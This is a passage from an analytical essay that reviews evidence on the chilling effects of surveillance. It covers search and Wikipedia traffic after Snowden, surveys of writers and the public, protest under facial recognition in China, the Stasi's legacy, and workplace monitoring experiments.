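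The school year could affect the number of views for all these articles. Many students in the United States finish their courses in May or June, and they have good reason to read about Iran or nationalism until then. Penney's straight lines do not account for seasons. With data from several earlier years, he could have measured the usual summer drop and subtracted it.

The Boston Marathon bombing on 15 April 2013 may also have raised the starting point, since it probably sent people to articles on terrorism and improvised explosives. According to Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, monthly views had ranged from a low of about 2.2 million to 3.0 million just before the disclosures, and they returned to 2.2 million within two months. They later dipped below 2.0 million, then settled a little below 2.5 million. This pattern could reflect a chilling effect or a spring peak followed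 by a return to the earlier level.

Penney's article counts also differ in coverage from his site-wide figures, which he labels as covering all platforms. According to *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers*, a review in The Signpost, the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers, the article counts include only desktop views, which mobile views were gradually replacing. A reader who switched from a laptop to a phone would therefore drop out of the article counts but stay in the site-wide total.

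The mismatch affects the long-term result most. A slow move to phones would produce a slow decline in the article counts, like the one after June 2013, even if nobody read less. It would not produce a sudden drop in one month, and it cannot explain why the counts rose until May. The counts for the comparison groups came from the same service as those for the terrorism articles and share the defect, so these groups are a fairer comparison than the site as a whole. Penney writes that site-wide traffic kept growing by about 114 million views a month, but his own estimates show growth slowing to about 67 million, although the slowdown could be chance.

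He also overstates how fast views of the 30 most sensitive articles later declined. He writes that they had 38,160 fewer views a month, but that number is the change in the trend. Their monthly views had been rising by 26,130 each month, so they then fell by about 12,030 each month.

Penney acknowledges that his data end in August 2014 and that he can't separate American readers from the rest, because the counts cover English Wikipedia worldwide. He also acknowledges that he can't know whether people read the same things elsewhere. His results are consistent with a modest chill on the most alarming subjects. They are weak evidence that a quarter of readers stayed away out of fear, and even weaker evidence that the effect was permanent.

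### How long it lasted, and where people went

Marthews and Tucker's figures stop at the end of 2013, so they can't show whether people returned to their old searches the following year. According to Penney, Sören Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015) used data from May 2013 to January 2014 to examine searches on Microsoft's Bing and the use of Tor, free software that hides who is visiting a website. It found that people changed their behaviour at once, but the changes "faded quickly".

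Preibusch and Penney could both be right, because they measured different things. Preibusch mainly tracked what people did to learn about privacy or protect it. A person can lose interest in the NSA by August and still feel uneasy about typing "dirty bomb", or install a privacy tool in June and never think about it again. Preibusch chose Bing partly for convenience and acknowledged that its users might behave differently from other people.

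Some of the missing searches may have moved to DuckDuckGo, but by the end of 2013 its traffic was only 0.4% of Google's. Tor grew from under 1 million daily users to more than 5 million in the summer and autumn of 2013, then settled at 2 to 3 million in early 2014. Its peak number of daily users was about one five-hundredth of Google's daily search volume. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* cites these numbers as a sign that few people switched.

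The small totals do not settle the question, because sensitive searches are also rare. If one Google search in 1,000 is sensitive and 5% of those disappear, Google loses 0.005% of its traffic. DuckDuckGo's traffic was 80 times that amount, so every missing search could have moved there and made up only a small part of its total.

The growth in Tor use is a poor measure of fear. Most of it came in a sudden surge that began in late August, more than two months after the first disclosures, and Tor's developers suspected that a botnet, a network of computers that criminals had infected, was responsible. The higher user count in early 2014 may include many frightened or curious people, but it doesn't show how many.

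Readers switching to Tor could not have caused the fall in Wikipedia views, because Wikipedia counts page loads, not visitors, and an article opened through Tor still counts.

Marthews and Tucker argue in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, a 2017 handbook chapter, that the studies after Snowden let policymakers stop asking whether surveillance chills people and start asking what to do about it. The search data do support an effect, and the pattern in American searches is hard to explain otherwise. But a sensible response also depends on how large the effect is, how long it lasts, and whether people find the information elsewhere, and the studies don't settle any of these questions.

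### Later cases

In 2012 Google began pooling the data it held on each user across its services, which created another natural experiment. Cooper (2023) found that sensitive searches fell by 3% to 7%, but for only one or two months. This drop is close to the American figure for 2013, although Google is an advertising business with no power to arrest anyone. If the thought of a fuller record is enough to deter people from such searches for a few weeks, part of the reaction in June 2013 may have been similarly short-lived.

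A more personal threat arose in June 2022, when the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Many states then banned abortion, and records of searches or menstrual cycles might help prosecutors there. Penney, Citron and Shore Ingber (2025) studied chilling effects on the use of period-tracking apps after the decision. But other researchers found that people searched more for information about abortion.

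A rise in searching doesn't rule out a chilling effect. The decision made such searches riskier, but it also made the information much more valuable to anyone who was pregnant or afraid of becoming so. Some people may have been too frightened to search while many more searched for the first time, and the total would show only the increase.

Period-tracking apps are easier to give up because a paper calendar does much the same job. People may therefore give up conveniences first, and stop seeking information they urgently need only later, if at all. To find the people who held back, researchers would have to follow the same users before and after the decision and compare states that banned abortion with states that did not.

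| Study | Effect | Size | Duration | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marthews and Tucker, US searches | Fewer searches that might bring trouble with the government | About 5% of the Trends index | Unknown after December 2013 | Some comparison terms may have risen because of events after June |
| *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, 2015 version, eleven countries | The same | About 10% of the index | Unknown after December 2013 | Few people used Google in China or South Korea |
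| Penney, 47 Wikipedia articles | Fewer views of terrorism-related articles | 24% at once, or about 10% after allowing for the site-wide fall | At least until August 2014, by his reading | The least sensitive articles fell almost as much |
| Preibusch, Bing and Tor | A burst of privacy-related behaviour | No single figure | Faded quickly | Interest in privacy is not the same as avoiding a subject |
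| Cooper, Google's pooling of data | Fewer sensitive searches | 3% to 7% | One or two months | Concerns a company, so it may not carry over to a government |

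## Speech, protest and trust under state surveillance

A person can read about nerve agents alone, but people who write essays, argue on Facebook or join marches want others to notice. Private channels therefore serve them less well than they serve readers, because someone who moves an argument from Facebook to a private conversation loses most of her audience. They also have more to fear from people other than officials, because friends and employers may react to a post whether or not an agency records it. Researchers who study public acts therefore have to separate fear of the state from ordinary reluctance to upset friends or employers.

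### What people reported after the disclosures

The Pew Research Center surveyed 475 American adults in the winter of 2014–15, about eighteen months after Snowden's disclosures. Of the 87% who had heard of the surveillance programs, 34% said they had taken at least one step to hide information from the government (Rainie and Madden, 2015, *Americans’ Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden*).

Some of the steps would have done little against the NSA. The most common, taken by 17%, was to change privacy settings on social media, which control what other users can see but not what a company hands over. Some 8% had made more phone calls instead of communicating online, although phone companies were giving the government records of their customers' calls. Talking more in person, as 14% had done, was a better substitute.

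In the same group, 13% had avoided certain terms in online messages and 11% had avoided certain terms in their searches. One respondent worried about looking things up "since it may appear suspicious, even if my reason is pure curiosity".

Some people also avoided privacy tools for fear that using them might attract attention. They had some reason to think so, since 49% of adults in the same survey considered it acceptable for the government to monitor someone who used encryption to hide files, and 65% accepted monitoring of someone who searched for words related to explosives and automatic weapons.

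Of the respondents, 52% were at least somewhat concerned about government surveillance, but only 22% of all adults said they had changed their use of any technology "somewhat" or "a great deal". Mary Madden, who co-wrote the report, told PBS MediaShift (2015) that the changes "don't yet match the level of concern". New habits take effort, and 54% of respondents expected difficulty finding tools that would give them more privacy.

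Writers reported more self-censorship than the public did. *Chilling Effects* (PEN American Center, 2013) presents PEN's survey of its own members. PEN is an association of writers, editors and translators that campaigns for free expression. The table compares the two groups' answers to similar questions.

| What people said they had done | Adults who knew of the programs (Pew, 2014–15) | PEN members who replied (October 2013) |
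|---|---|---|
| Used social media less | 15% | 28% |
| Avoided certain terms or topics in private or online communication | 13% | 24% |
| Avoided certain searches or websites | 11% | 16% |

The wording and the dates differ, so the gaps are only approximate. Writers also have more reason than most people to research and discuss sensitive subjects.

The members mostly gave up things they could easily do without, as the decision rule predicts. While 28% had cut back on social media, 16% had avoided writing or speaking about a topic, which many members do for a living. Only 3% had declined to meet someone whom the government might consider a threat. The rule also fits the case of a writer who gave up an idea for a book on civil defence in the Cold War because of how searches for "nuclear blast" and "bomb shelters" might look. The book was only an idea, so the writer could not yet know whether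 it was worth any risk.

Some members feared for other people. While preparing for a literary festival, one avoided politics on a Skype call with a Palestinian writer in the West Bank, for fear that a controversial remark might make it harder for the writer to travel. Among members who communicated with people abroad at least weekly, 34% had avoided writing or speaking on a topic or had seriously considered doing so, compared with 22% of other members. Looking only at personal risk would miss part of this effect, since someone willing to endanger her own reputation may still refuse to endanger a friend.

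By contrast, a political cartoonist recalled expecting tax audits and phone taps during the Nixon years and finding them irritating but inspiring. This is the reactance that White and Zimbardo considered in their marijuana experiment. But the cartoonist thought the surveillance of 2013 was far more serious.

### How far to believe the answers

PEN e-mailed the survey to 6,570 members, and 528 completed it, a response rate of 8%. The FDR Group, which ran the survey, gives a margin of error of 4 percentage points, but that accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, and these members chose whether to answer. If none of the members who didn't respond had avoided a topic, 1.3% of those e-mailed would have done so, compared with 16% of respondents.

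The FDR Group acknowledges that members with no interest in surveillance may have deleted the e-mailed invitation, and that those most worried about online monitoring may have refused to answer an online survey, which would bias the results in the other direction. One respondent said taking the survey made them somewhat nervous. The invitation came from PEN's executive director, and PEN had already filed a court brief supporting a lawsuit against the surveillance, so members could easily guess which answers would help its cause. *Chilling Effects* is good evidence that some writers held back and of what they gave up, but it is not a reliable measure of how many did.

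PEN's next survey had the same weakness. Its 772 respondents, in 50 countries, were self-selected, and those in liberal democracies worried about surveillance nearly as much as those in countries with long histories of spying on their own people (The Intercept, 2015). This does not show that the two groups face similar danger, and writers in police states may also be less willing to tell a foreign organisation what they fear.

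Pew started with a much better sample, but it also lost people. Its polling firm invited 1,537 members of a representative panel to join a year of surveys, and 475 of them took this one. The firm adjusted the results for traits such as age, income and education, but it could not adjust for how much people mind answering questions about themselves, which probably affects who agrees to a year of surveys.

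Traffic records offer a partial check on survey answers. In Pew's survey, 10% of those who knew of the surveillance programs said they had since used a search engine that doesn't keep their history. Yet traffic to DuckDuckGo, the best known of these, remained tiny beside Google's. Some respondents could have tried DuckDuckGo once and gone back to Google, which would count in the survey but barely affect the traffic. If so, the survey measures how many people ever reacted, not how many still behave differently. Small percentages also represent very few people. The 2% who said they had used Tor were about eight respondents.

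People may also say surveillance caused changes that they made for other reasons. One of Pew's respondents had chosen stronger passwords because of data thefts from retailers, and another was more careful about posting "for personal reasons". Others may have changed without knowing it. One respondent who reported no change added "at least consciously". If Penney is right that much conformity is automatic, surveys will miss it.

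In an earlier Pew poll, 86% of Americans were willing to discuss the Snowden story in person, but only 42% of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about it, according to The Week's *Poll*. The headline described this as self-censorship. But people may avoid posting about any divisive subject, so the gap would be evidence of a chilling effect from surveillance only if it were wider for the NSA than for, say, abortion or gun control.

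In both surveys, people described caution far more often than self-discipline. They named the watcher, chose another channel or worried about a particular misunderstanding. The surveys do not show how long this caution lasted, because both organisations asked only about changes since the disclosures began and did not question the same people again after the news had faded.

### Reminders of surveillance in experiments

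Controlled experiments don't depend on what people remember doing. In a 2016 article, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff asked whether surveillance strengthens the "spiral of silence". According to this theory, people tend to keep quiet when they believe the majority disagrees with them (Wayne State University, *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media*).

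Stoycheff randomly chose some of her 255 participants to see a reminder that the NSA monitors what citizens do online. All the participants then saw an invented Facebook post about US air strikes against the Islamic State group and said how willing they would be to comment on it, share it, like it or write a post of their own.

The reminder of surveillance made participants less willing to speak mainly when they considered the surveillance justified and thought that most Americans disagreed with them. It did not silence participants in general, and among those who considered the surveillance unjustified, the opinions of others made little difference.

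Stoycheff's result fits conformity better than fear of punishment. If people were simply afraid of punishment, we would expect the reverse, since those who distrust the NSA should fear it most. People who accept the watcher's authority may care more about looking respectable to it, especially when they already feel outnumbered.

The evidence is thin, however. Stoycheff assigned the reminder at random, but not people's opinions about surveillance or their beliefs about the majority, so participants who approved of surveillance may also have differed from the others in age, politics or temperament. Dividing 255 people by reminder, attitude and perceived majority also leaves small groups, in which chance can produce a striking pattern. And participants reported only what they would do with a post that none of their friends would see.

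In 2019, Stoycheff and her colleagues found that the thought of government surveillance weakened people's intentions to take part in lawful politics as well as their intentions to commit illegal acts. A government that advertises its surveillance to deter criminals may therefore deter petitioners too. These results concern intentions, which people often fail to carry out even without surveillance.

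In a later experiment, Stoycheff showed 540 Americans either a cookie notice, which suggested surveillance, or a notice about content moderation, which suggested censorship. Festic, Büchi and colleagues report in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* that both notices provoked negative feelings, but only the cookie notice had a chilling effect. If this holds more widely, disliking a website's rules is not enough to make people hold back.

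In *Tearing the Veil of Privacy Law* (2013), Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert studied publicity instead of state surveillance. Participants played dictator games for real money, in which one person decides how to divide a sum with another who has no say. They could accept payment for letting the researchers publish personal information about them online. The mere option to consent was "sufficient to generate chilling effects", by which Hermstrüwer and Dickert mean that people departed less from social norms.

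The norm in a dictator game is presumably to share, so the people whom Hermstrüwer and Dickert describe as chilled may just have been more generous. Keeping the money is lawful, but few would think society is harmed when people do it less. The finding is better evidence of conformity than of lost speech. It still suggests that people adjust to an audience that holds no power over them. Hermstrüwer and Dickert point out in a later article, *Sharing is daring*, that the only immediate risk was publicity on a Google website.

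They also tested a common remedy, a right to have one's information deleted. It did not reduce the effect, and most participants left their information online even though deleting it cost them little. Participants who expected never to use the right had no reason to let it influence them, so a promise to erase records may do little to reassure people when they decide what to do.

None of these sessions lasted long enough to show whether people get used to reminders. In a study published in 2026, Festic and her colleagues followed 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland for six weeks. They contacted each participant 19 times, each time choosing at random how much the participant would read about companies and governments collecting their data. Participants then rated how comfortable they felt searching for information, sharing opinions and disclosing personal details online.

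After reading more about data collection than usual, people felt less comfortable with all three activities. The study compared each participant with herself rather than one group with another, so a naturally timid person can't distort the result. But the people who had read the most over the six weeks did not reliably end up less comfortable than those who had read the least.

That pattern suggests a passing reaction, not a lasting change. But the study may have been a weak test of whether the effect accumulates. If a coin toss had decided whether each of the 19 contacts carried a reminder, more than four in five people would have received between 7 and 12 reminders, so most would have differed little in exposure. Six weeks is also short if habits take years to form. Festic and her colleagues measured comfort, and participants who felt uneasy may have posted anyway.

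### Staying away from institutions that keep records

Surveillance can also keep people from seeking help. The sociologist Sarah Brayne called this "system avoidance" in *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (2014). She suspected that people who have had trouble with the police stay away from institutions that keep formal records, such as hospitals, banks, schools and regular employers, because the records might help the authorities find them.

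Brayne used two American surveys that had followed young people into adulthood, with 15,170 and 8,894 respondents. People who had been stopped, arrested, convicted or imprisoned were less likely than others to deal with medical, financial and educational institutions or to hold a regular job. They were no less likely to belong to civic or religious groups, which keep few records that would interest the police.

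The comparison with churches and clubs helps rule out the possibility that people with police records withdraw from everything. But employers and banks turn many of these people away, while churches rarely do, so some people without jobs may have applied for many and been rejected. The medical result is stronger evidence of avoidance because it concerns people who thought they needed care and did not get it, though cost could explain some of those cases.

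A person who avoids hospitals but still attends church is probably being cautious, since someone who had adopted the standard of the police would have no reason to avoid a doctor. Her caution may still last for life, because a criminal record does not expire when the sentence ends. In his interview with Hendrix, Penney described people who avoid social services or counselling because they fear that a counsellor can see what the courts and police have collected about them. They are reacting to the linked system of records that Haggerty and Ericson described, whether or not the counsellor has that access.

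The harm may be greater than any the search data can show, because someone who puts off treatment may become seriously ill, while most people can do without an idle search about terrorism. It also falls mainly on groups that already have less access to doctors and banks, since the police in the United States disproportionately stop and arrest poor and Black people.

### Activists, dissidents and visa holders

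Penney's theory predicts a stronger chilling effect when people believe the state is interested in them personally. Activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe have good reason to believe this. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that technicians from the Chinese company Huawei had helped Ugandan officials get into the encrypted messages of the opposition politician Bobi Wine, and that the police used what they found to disrupt his plans. Huawei denied the allegations.

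In a 2024 study, Daragh Murray, Pete Fussey and their colleagues interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe about surveillance. Interviewees described censoring themselves and becoming wary of whom they met and what they said. Murray and his colleagues argue that the damage goes beyond individual speech, because people who cannot trust one another cannot organise an effective opposition.

That claim agrees with Jann and Schottmüller's model of isolated prisoners. It also shows that individual measures miss people who stay home because others are afraid. Suppose ten people would each attend a meeting only if they expected at least seven others. If three become afraid and stay home, the other seven will too, although surveillance has not frightened them directly.

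Interviews can show how people reason and what they have given up, but not how common such cases are. Researchers who look for victims of surveillance tend to find those who noticed it. In both countries the authorities have also arrested and beaten opponents, so frightened interviewees may be reacting more to the violence than to the monitoring. The two are hard to separate, since activists fear surveillance largely because the police use it to choose whom to beat. If so, their restraint is caution, and it should ease once they believe the arrests have ended.

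Twitter users in Hong Kong deleted posts after the national security law of 2020, but Mak and colleagues (2024) found no direct chilling effect on political expression on Facebook in a two-wave survey of 504 residents, summarised by Festic and her colleagues. Opponents of the government feared the law more, which led them to manage their privacy more carefully, and those who did so were more politically engaged.

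The two findings may be compatible. Twitter posts are normally public, but Facebook users can limit posts to friends, so a frightened opponent might delete tweets and move to a smaller audience on Facebook. The survey also reached only people willing to answer political questions under the new law.

US policy gives foreigners reason to think about what they post online. Since 2019 the United States has required nearly all visa applicants to list the social media accounts they have used in the previous five years, and in June 2025 it told applicants for student and exchange visas to make their profiles public. The government also tried to deport several foreign students and scholars over their pro-Palestinian activism. In September 2025 William Young, a federal judge in Boston, ruled that officials had unlawfully chilled the speech of non-citizen academics, after professors testified that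 they had avoided protests or held back from writing.

The ruling differs from *Laird v. Tatum* because the academics could point to arrests, not just files. It rests on individual testimony, which can prove that a chilling effect occurred but not how many people it affected. In October 2025 the United Auto Workers and two other unions sued over the government's monitoring of non-citizens' posts, and reported that many of the members they surveyed had changed their online behavior. Like PEN, the unions were campaigning against the practice their survey asked about.

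Comparing foreign students with their American classmates before and after June 2025 would better measure the effect, because both groups saw the same news but only the foreign students faced the visa check. Even then, a student might return to her old habits once she had a visa, or stay silent because she would need another. Only a return to old habits would show that the effect ended with the surveillance, and neither outcome would show that she had adopted the government's opinions.

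### Facial recognition and protest in China

Chinese officials often deliberately tell people that they are being watched. Daymude and colleagues quote the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, assuring users that "the cyber police are right by your side". Street cameras serve as a similar warning, and facial recognition software makes it more credible because it can identify people in a crowd.

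In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of local governments' contracts for facial recognition with data on protests and other unrest since the early 2010s. They found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest and that the purchases reduced later unrest.

Simply comparing cities would have obscured the second finding, because officials buy cameras where people protest. The cities with the most cameras may also have the most protests, which would make the cameras seem useless or even counterproductive. Beraja and his colleagues therefore used the weather, which officials can't control. People are more likely to protest on fine days, so the researchers tested whether fine weather led to less unrest where the local government had already bought more facial recognition.

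Suppose a city without surveillance technology has 2 protests in a rainy month and 10 in a fine one, while a similar city with the technology has 2 and 6. Fine weather adds 8 protests in the first city and 4 in the second, so the technology appears to have prevented half of the extra protests. If people in the second city were just less inclined to protest, it would probably have had fewer protests in the rainy month too.

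The design makes a real effect on protest likely, but it can't show how many people chose to stay at home. Police could use the software to find organisers and detain them before a march, or to send officers to a square before a crowd gathers. The number of protests would then have fallen because of arrests rather than fear. The data on unrest also come largely from news reports, so officials who became better at suppressing both news and crowds would appear to have prevented more protests than they had.

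To the extent that people did stay at home, the result doesn't suggest that they had come to agree with the government. Fine weather still brought people out, though in smaller numbers. Beraja and his colleagues studied a period when the number of cameras was growing, so their data can't show what would happen if the government removed them.

### After the Stasi

East Germany offers the missing test because its state surveillance ended. By 1989 the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had roughly 90,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 unofficial informers in a country of about 16 million people. Informers reported on colleagues, neighbours, friends and sometimes spouses. The Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, and within months both the state and the Stasi had collapsed.

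In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), the economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch studied whether the effects of Stasi surveillance lasted. They compared counties with many informers per resident to counties with few. This comparison can mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more heavily where people were already hostile to the state or where there were important factories. Residents of those counties might have differed from others even without informers.

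Lichter and his colleagues dealt with this by comparing neighbouring counties across district borders. East Germany had 15 districts, counting East Berlin, and each district's Stasi office had some freedom in how intensively it recruited. Two counties on either side of a border could therefore share a landscape, industries and history but have different numbers of informers. Suppose one had 5 informers per 1,000 residents and the other 3, and that 36% of people in the first and 40% in the second later said that strangers could be trusted. One such pair would not show that informers reduced trust, but if the more heavily infiltrated side is usually less trusting across many pairs, the informers are the likely cause.

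In the years after German reunification in 1990, people in East German counties where the Stasi had had more informers trusted each other and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes and were more exposed to unemployment. The study's design gives good reason to think that the informers caused these differences. Because it compares East German counties with each other, it can't measure any harm that the Stasi did to all East Germans equally.

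These effects outlasted the surveillance, which is the first requirement for self-discipline. But people can have low trust without still behaving as the Stasi wanted. From 1992, East Germans could read their own files, and many found reports by people they had considered friends. Someone who learns that a colleague informed on her has good reason to be wary of colleagues, but she may still speak freely against the old regime and vote for whom she likes.

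The losses of income also have several possible causes. People who don't trust strangers may be slower to start a business, change jobs or do business with someone new. But the Stasi also intervened directly in people's lives, for example by blocking a university place or a promotion. Someone whose education was cut short in this way in 1980 could still be earning less in 2000 because of how the Stasi had used its information, even if she was not afraid and had never known she was being watched.

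## Trying new things at work while observed

East German counties with more Stasi informers had lower incomes after 1990, but income data can't show whether people there had become less willing to try new things. Workplace studies offer more direct evidence because researchers can record how people do a job as well as how much they produce.

An experiment looks like a mistake while it is under way. Suppose an assembly-line worker has five ideas for speeding up her task, and testing each one takes an hour and reduces her output by 20 units. Four fail, and the fifth adds 5 units an hour for the next 200 hours, so she loses 100 units and gains 1,000. But a manager who walks past during a test sees a worker ignoring her instructions and falling behind, and four times out of five he is right that the new method is worse. If the company pays her by the shift, she earns nothing from the extra output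 but risks a reprimand, so she will probably keep to the approved method whenever he is in sight.

People may also become more conventional under observation without weighing the consequences. The psychologist Robert Zajonc argued in 1965 that the mere presence of others arouses people and makes them more likely to do whatever comes most readily. This helps when the habitual response is the right one. Floyd Allport had found in the 1920s that people did simple tasks better alongside others and complex tasks better alone. In an experiment by Margaret Matlin and Zajonc (1968), people gave word associations faster in front of an audience but chose more common words.

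### Hidden improvements in a Chinese factory

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a 14,000-worker mobile phone plant in southern China, owned by a contract manufacturer he calls Precision. Managers could see across floors the length of several football fields, and hat colours showed each person's job and rank.

Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the production lines as ordinary recruits. Only the general manager and the heads of operations and human resources knew who they were. The students lived in the factory dormitories and worked shifts of up to twelve hours. During breaks they told Bernstein what they had seen. He waited in an office on another floor because a foreigner on the lines would have changed how people behaved. In eleven working days the students collected about 800 hours of observations.

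Their new colleagues taught them one way to do the job and another to use when they were being watched. At one station, for example, the official method was to stick barcode labels on the parts one at a time and then scan them. The workers instead scanned the labels while they were still on the roll and then applied them with one hand, which one student judged at least four times faster. When a manager, customer or inspector approached, the staff who delivered materials passed warnings down the floor, everyone returned to the official method, and output fell. The workers did not share their methods through the suggestion boxes, which stayed empty.

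The workers earned a flat rate per shift, so they gained no money from these improvements. They mostly wanted to meet their targets without trouble. They also thought persuading managers would take too much effort. A former line worker who now trained others said that managers would ask, "How do we know how much value this has?" Workers could answer only with data from the kind of trial they were not allowed to run.

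Some hidden practices were less clearly improvements. Workers cut the fingertips off their protective gloves, and one student's colleagues encouraged her to inspect two phones at once. The hourly totals on the whiteboard always matched the target, and one student suspected that the man who supplied the numbers made them up.

These workers were cautious, since they followed the official method only while an outsider could see them. The open floor let them see managers coming from far away, so unlike Bentham's prisoners, they knew when it was safe to use their own methods. A watcher they could not see might have stopped them from using those methods, or from ever developing them.

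### Curtains around the lines

Bernstein returned about ten months later, when the plant was mainly making USB cards that connected computers to mobile networks. He planned to test the effect of making the lines even more visible, and asked the engineers to hang a curtain between two of them so that they wouldn't influence each other. When a worker remarked that the line would be much more productive if the curtain went all the way around it, he dropped his plan and tested her idea.

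Bernstein chose two of the sixteen lines at random and enclosed them with curtains from 28 June to the end of November 2009. Each line ran a day shift and a night shift, so he could compare four curtained line-shifts with 28 open ones. The table shows the average number of defect-free units per hour before and after the curtains went up. The changes are calculated from his averages.

| Lines | Before | After | Change |
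|---|---|---|---|
| Curtained, both shifts | 216.0 | 240.0 | +24.0 |
| Open, both shifts | 219.1 | 218.2 | −0.9 |
| Curtained, day | 220.1 | 233.1 | +12.9 |
| Open, day | 219.2 | 215.4 | −3.8 |
| Curtained, night | 211.7 | 246.9 | +35.2 |
| Open, night | 218.9 | 220.9 | +2.0 |

Output on the curtained lines rose by 24.9 units an hour relative to the open lines, or about 12%. Bernstein describes the gain as "as much as 10–15 percent", and it lasted for the five months of the experiment. His other estimates, which allow for differences between lines and days, are as low as 14.5 units, or about 7%. His most cautious calculation uses only two averages for each line, one from before the curtains and one from after. It gives a gain of 21 units with a margin of error of about 19 either way, so the true gain could be from about 1% to 19%.

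Workers may also have produced more because they felt special or knew that someone was studying them, which researchers call a Hawthorne effect. Bernstein argues against this because the night shift believed the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing. But the crews exchanged shifts roughly once a month, so each crew also worked days behind the curtain. A better argument is that the gain lasted, since the excitement of a new curtain should wear off within five months.

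The gain at night was about twice the gain during the day. If the curtains worked by hiding people from managers, one might expect a larger gain during the day, when more managers are presumably around. The curtained lines had been slower than the others at night, so part of their night gain may be a return to normal.

### Why the curtains helped

The workers said the curtains helped in three ways that mattered about equally. They could solve small problems as they arose, for instance by moving to help at a station that had fallen behind. They could test new ideas before explaining them to anyone, and they no longer lost time to visitors or to hiding what they did. If the workers were right about the proportions, testing new ideas accounts for only about 8 of the 25 extra units an hour.

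The students counted 16 innovations that workers tried in the first week, some of them old ideas they hadn't had a chance to try. On one line, the computers showed error messages in English, which few workers could read, so the workers used to stop and wait for an engineer. After the curtain went up, they copied down the messages and found an English-speaking manager to translate them. They posted the translations beside the screens and could then fix many of the faults themselves. Although this was hardly risky or secret, a worker writing notes looks idle from a distance.

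Behind the curtains, workers could still see one another, and the company's computers still recorded output hour by hour. Managers could no longer see how the work was done, but they could still judge the results. Prat's advisers gave honest advice under the same arrangement. Many people went inside to see what had changed, but only after about a month, when analysts noticed the higher output.

Bernstein could not take the curtains down to see whether output fell again, because the factory was too busy before the winter holidays and changed its products afterwards. Fewer than half of the workers on these lines came back after the Chinese New Year.

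The experiment covered two lines in one factory, so a single resourceful line leader could account for much of the difference. The students thought that Chinese norms against pointing out a superior's mistakes in public gave workers another reason to hide improvements. In a workplace where people criticise procedures openly, curtains might help less. Bernstein also notes that all his evidence is about group privacy, and that individual privacy might work differently.

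### Creativity behind a one-way mirror

Laboratory experiments can better isolate the effect of observation, though their tasks are further from ordinary work. For *Social Influences on Creativity*, a 1984 conference paper that became a journal article in 1990, Amabile, Goldfarb and Brackfield asked 40 female students to make a collage that conveyed silliness. Half of them worked beside a one-way mirror and believed that people behind it could see them. For the others, a heavy curtain covered the mirror. Separately, half of the women expected artists to evaluate their collages. Nobody actually watched, and ten artists later rated all the collages without knowing who had made them.

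| | Believed nobody was watching | Believed someone was watching |
|---|---|---|
| Expected no evaluation | 24.3 | 20.6 |
| Expected evaluation | 19.2 | 17.4 |

Believing that someone was watching lowered creativity ratings by an average of 2.7 points on a 40-point scale, and expecting to be evaluated lowered them by 4.2. Only the effect of evaluation was statistically significant. If being watched had no effect, a drop of 2.7 points or more would still appear by chance nearly 9% of the time. With only ten women in each group, the true effect of being watched could be zero or a loss of almost 6 points.

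The experiment also could not fully separate the effect of being watched from the effect of being judged. Amabile told some of the women that the people behind the mirror were just students waiting for a vision experiment, but they still worried more about being evaluated than women with no audience did. She doubts that any audience of ordinary people can seem to pass no judgement at all.

Expecting to be evaluated had a clearer effect in a companion experiment, in which 48 women wrote short poems. On a similar scale, those who expected judges to rate their poems scored about 17, and the others about 23. Working beside three other writers made no difference.

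Later accounts of the mirror experiment became more confident than its data justified. Amabile (1985) wrote of "possible undermining effects of surveillance". *How your work environment influences your creativity*, a much later summary for general readers from the Center for Positive Organizations, lists surveillance among conditions that "can kill creativity". Nobody appears to have repeated the mirror experiment with a sample large enough to settle the matter.

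The closest later tests concern people who work alongside others. The first of two studies in Shalley's *Effects of Coaction, Expected Evaluation, and Goal-Setting on Creativity and Productivity* (1995) found high creativity when people worked alone, whereas working alongside others had made no difference to Amabile's poets. The second study found the most creative work among people who worked alone, had a goal of being creative and expected evaluation. This suggests that evaluation need not suppress creativity when people know that the evaluator wants new ideas.

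### Electronic monitoring

Many companies now monitor their staff with software that counts keystrokes, records calls or tracks locations. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, report the relationship between such monitoring and other measures as a correlation from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. A correlation of 0.1 is small. If a company monitored half of its workers, a correlation of 0.1 would mean that the average monitored worker scored higher than about 58% of unmonitored workers.

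*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples totaling 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples, many of which were presumably also in the 2020 analysis.

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 | Siegel and colleagues, 2022 |
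|---|---|---|
| Performance, all measures | 0.05 (could be zero) | −0.01 (could be zero) |
| Performance of the main task | 0.11 | not separated |
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (could be zero) | −0.10 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing online | not included | 0.09 |

The final version of *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022), with 94 samples, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, although an earlier version had found a small gain. It still found that monitoring increases stress. The link with counterproductive behaviour is harder to interpret, because workers may resent monitoring and retaliate, or companies may monitor the places where staff already misbehave.

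In the 2020 version, the correlation between monitoring and task performance varied with the purpose of the monitoring. It was 0.20 for safety or administration, a category that includes body cameras for police officers, and 0.08 for appraising staff or preventing losses. When employers gave no reason, it was −0.05, which could be chance. Siegel and colleagues could not confirm that purpose matters, because they had too few studies of each kind and the differences between the kinds were small.

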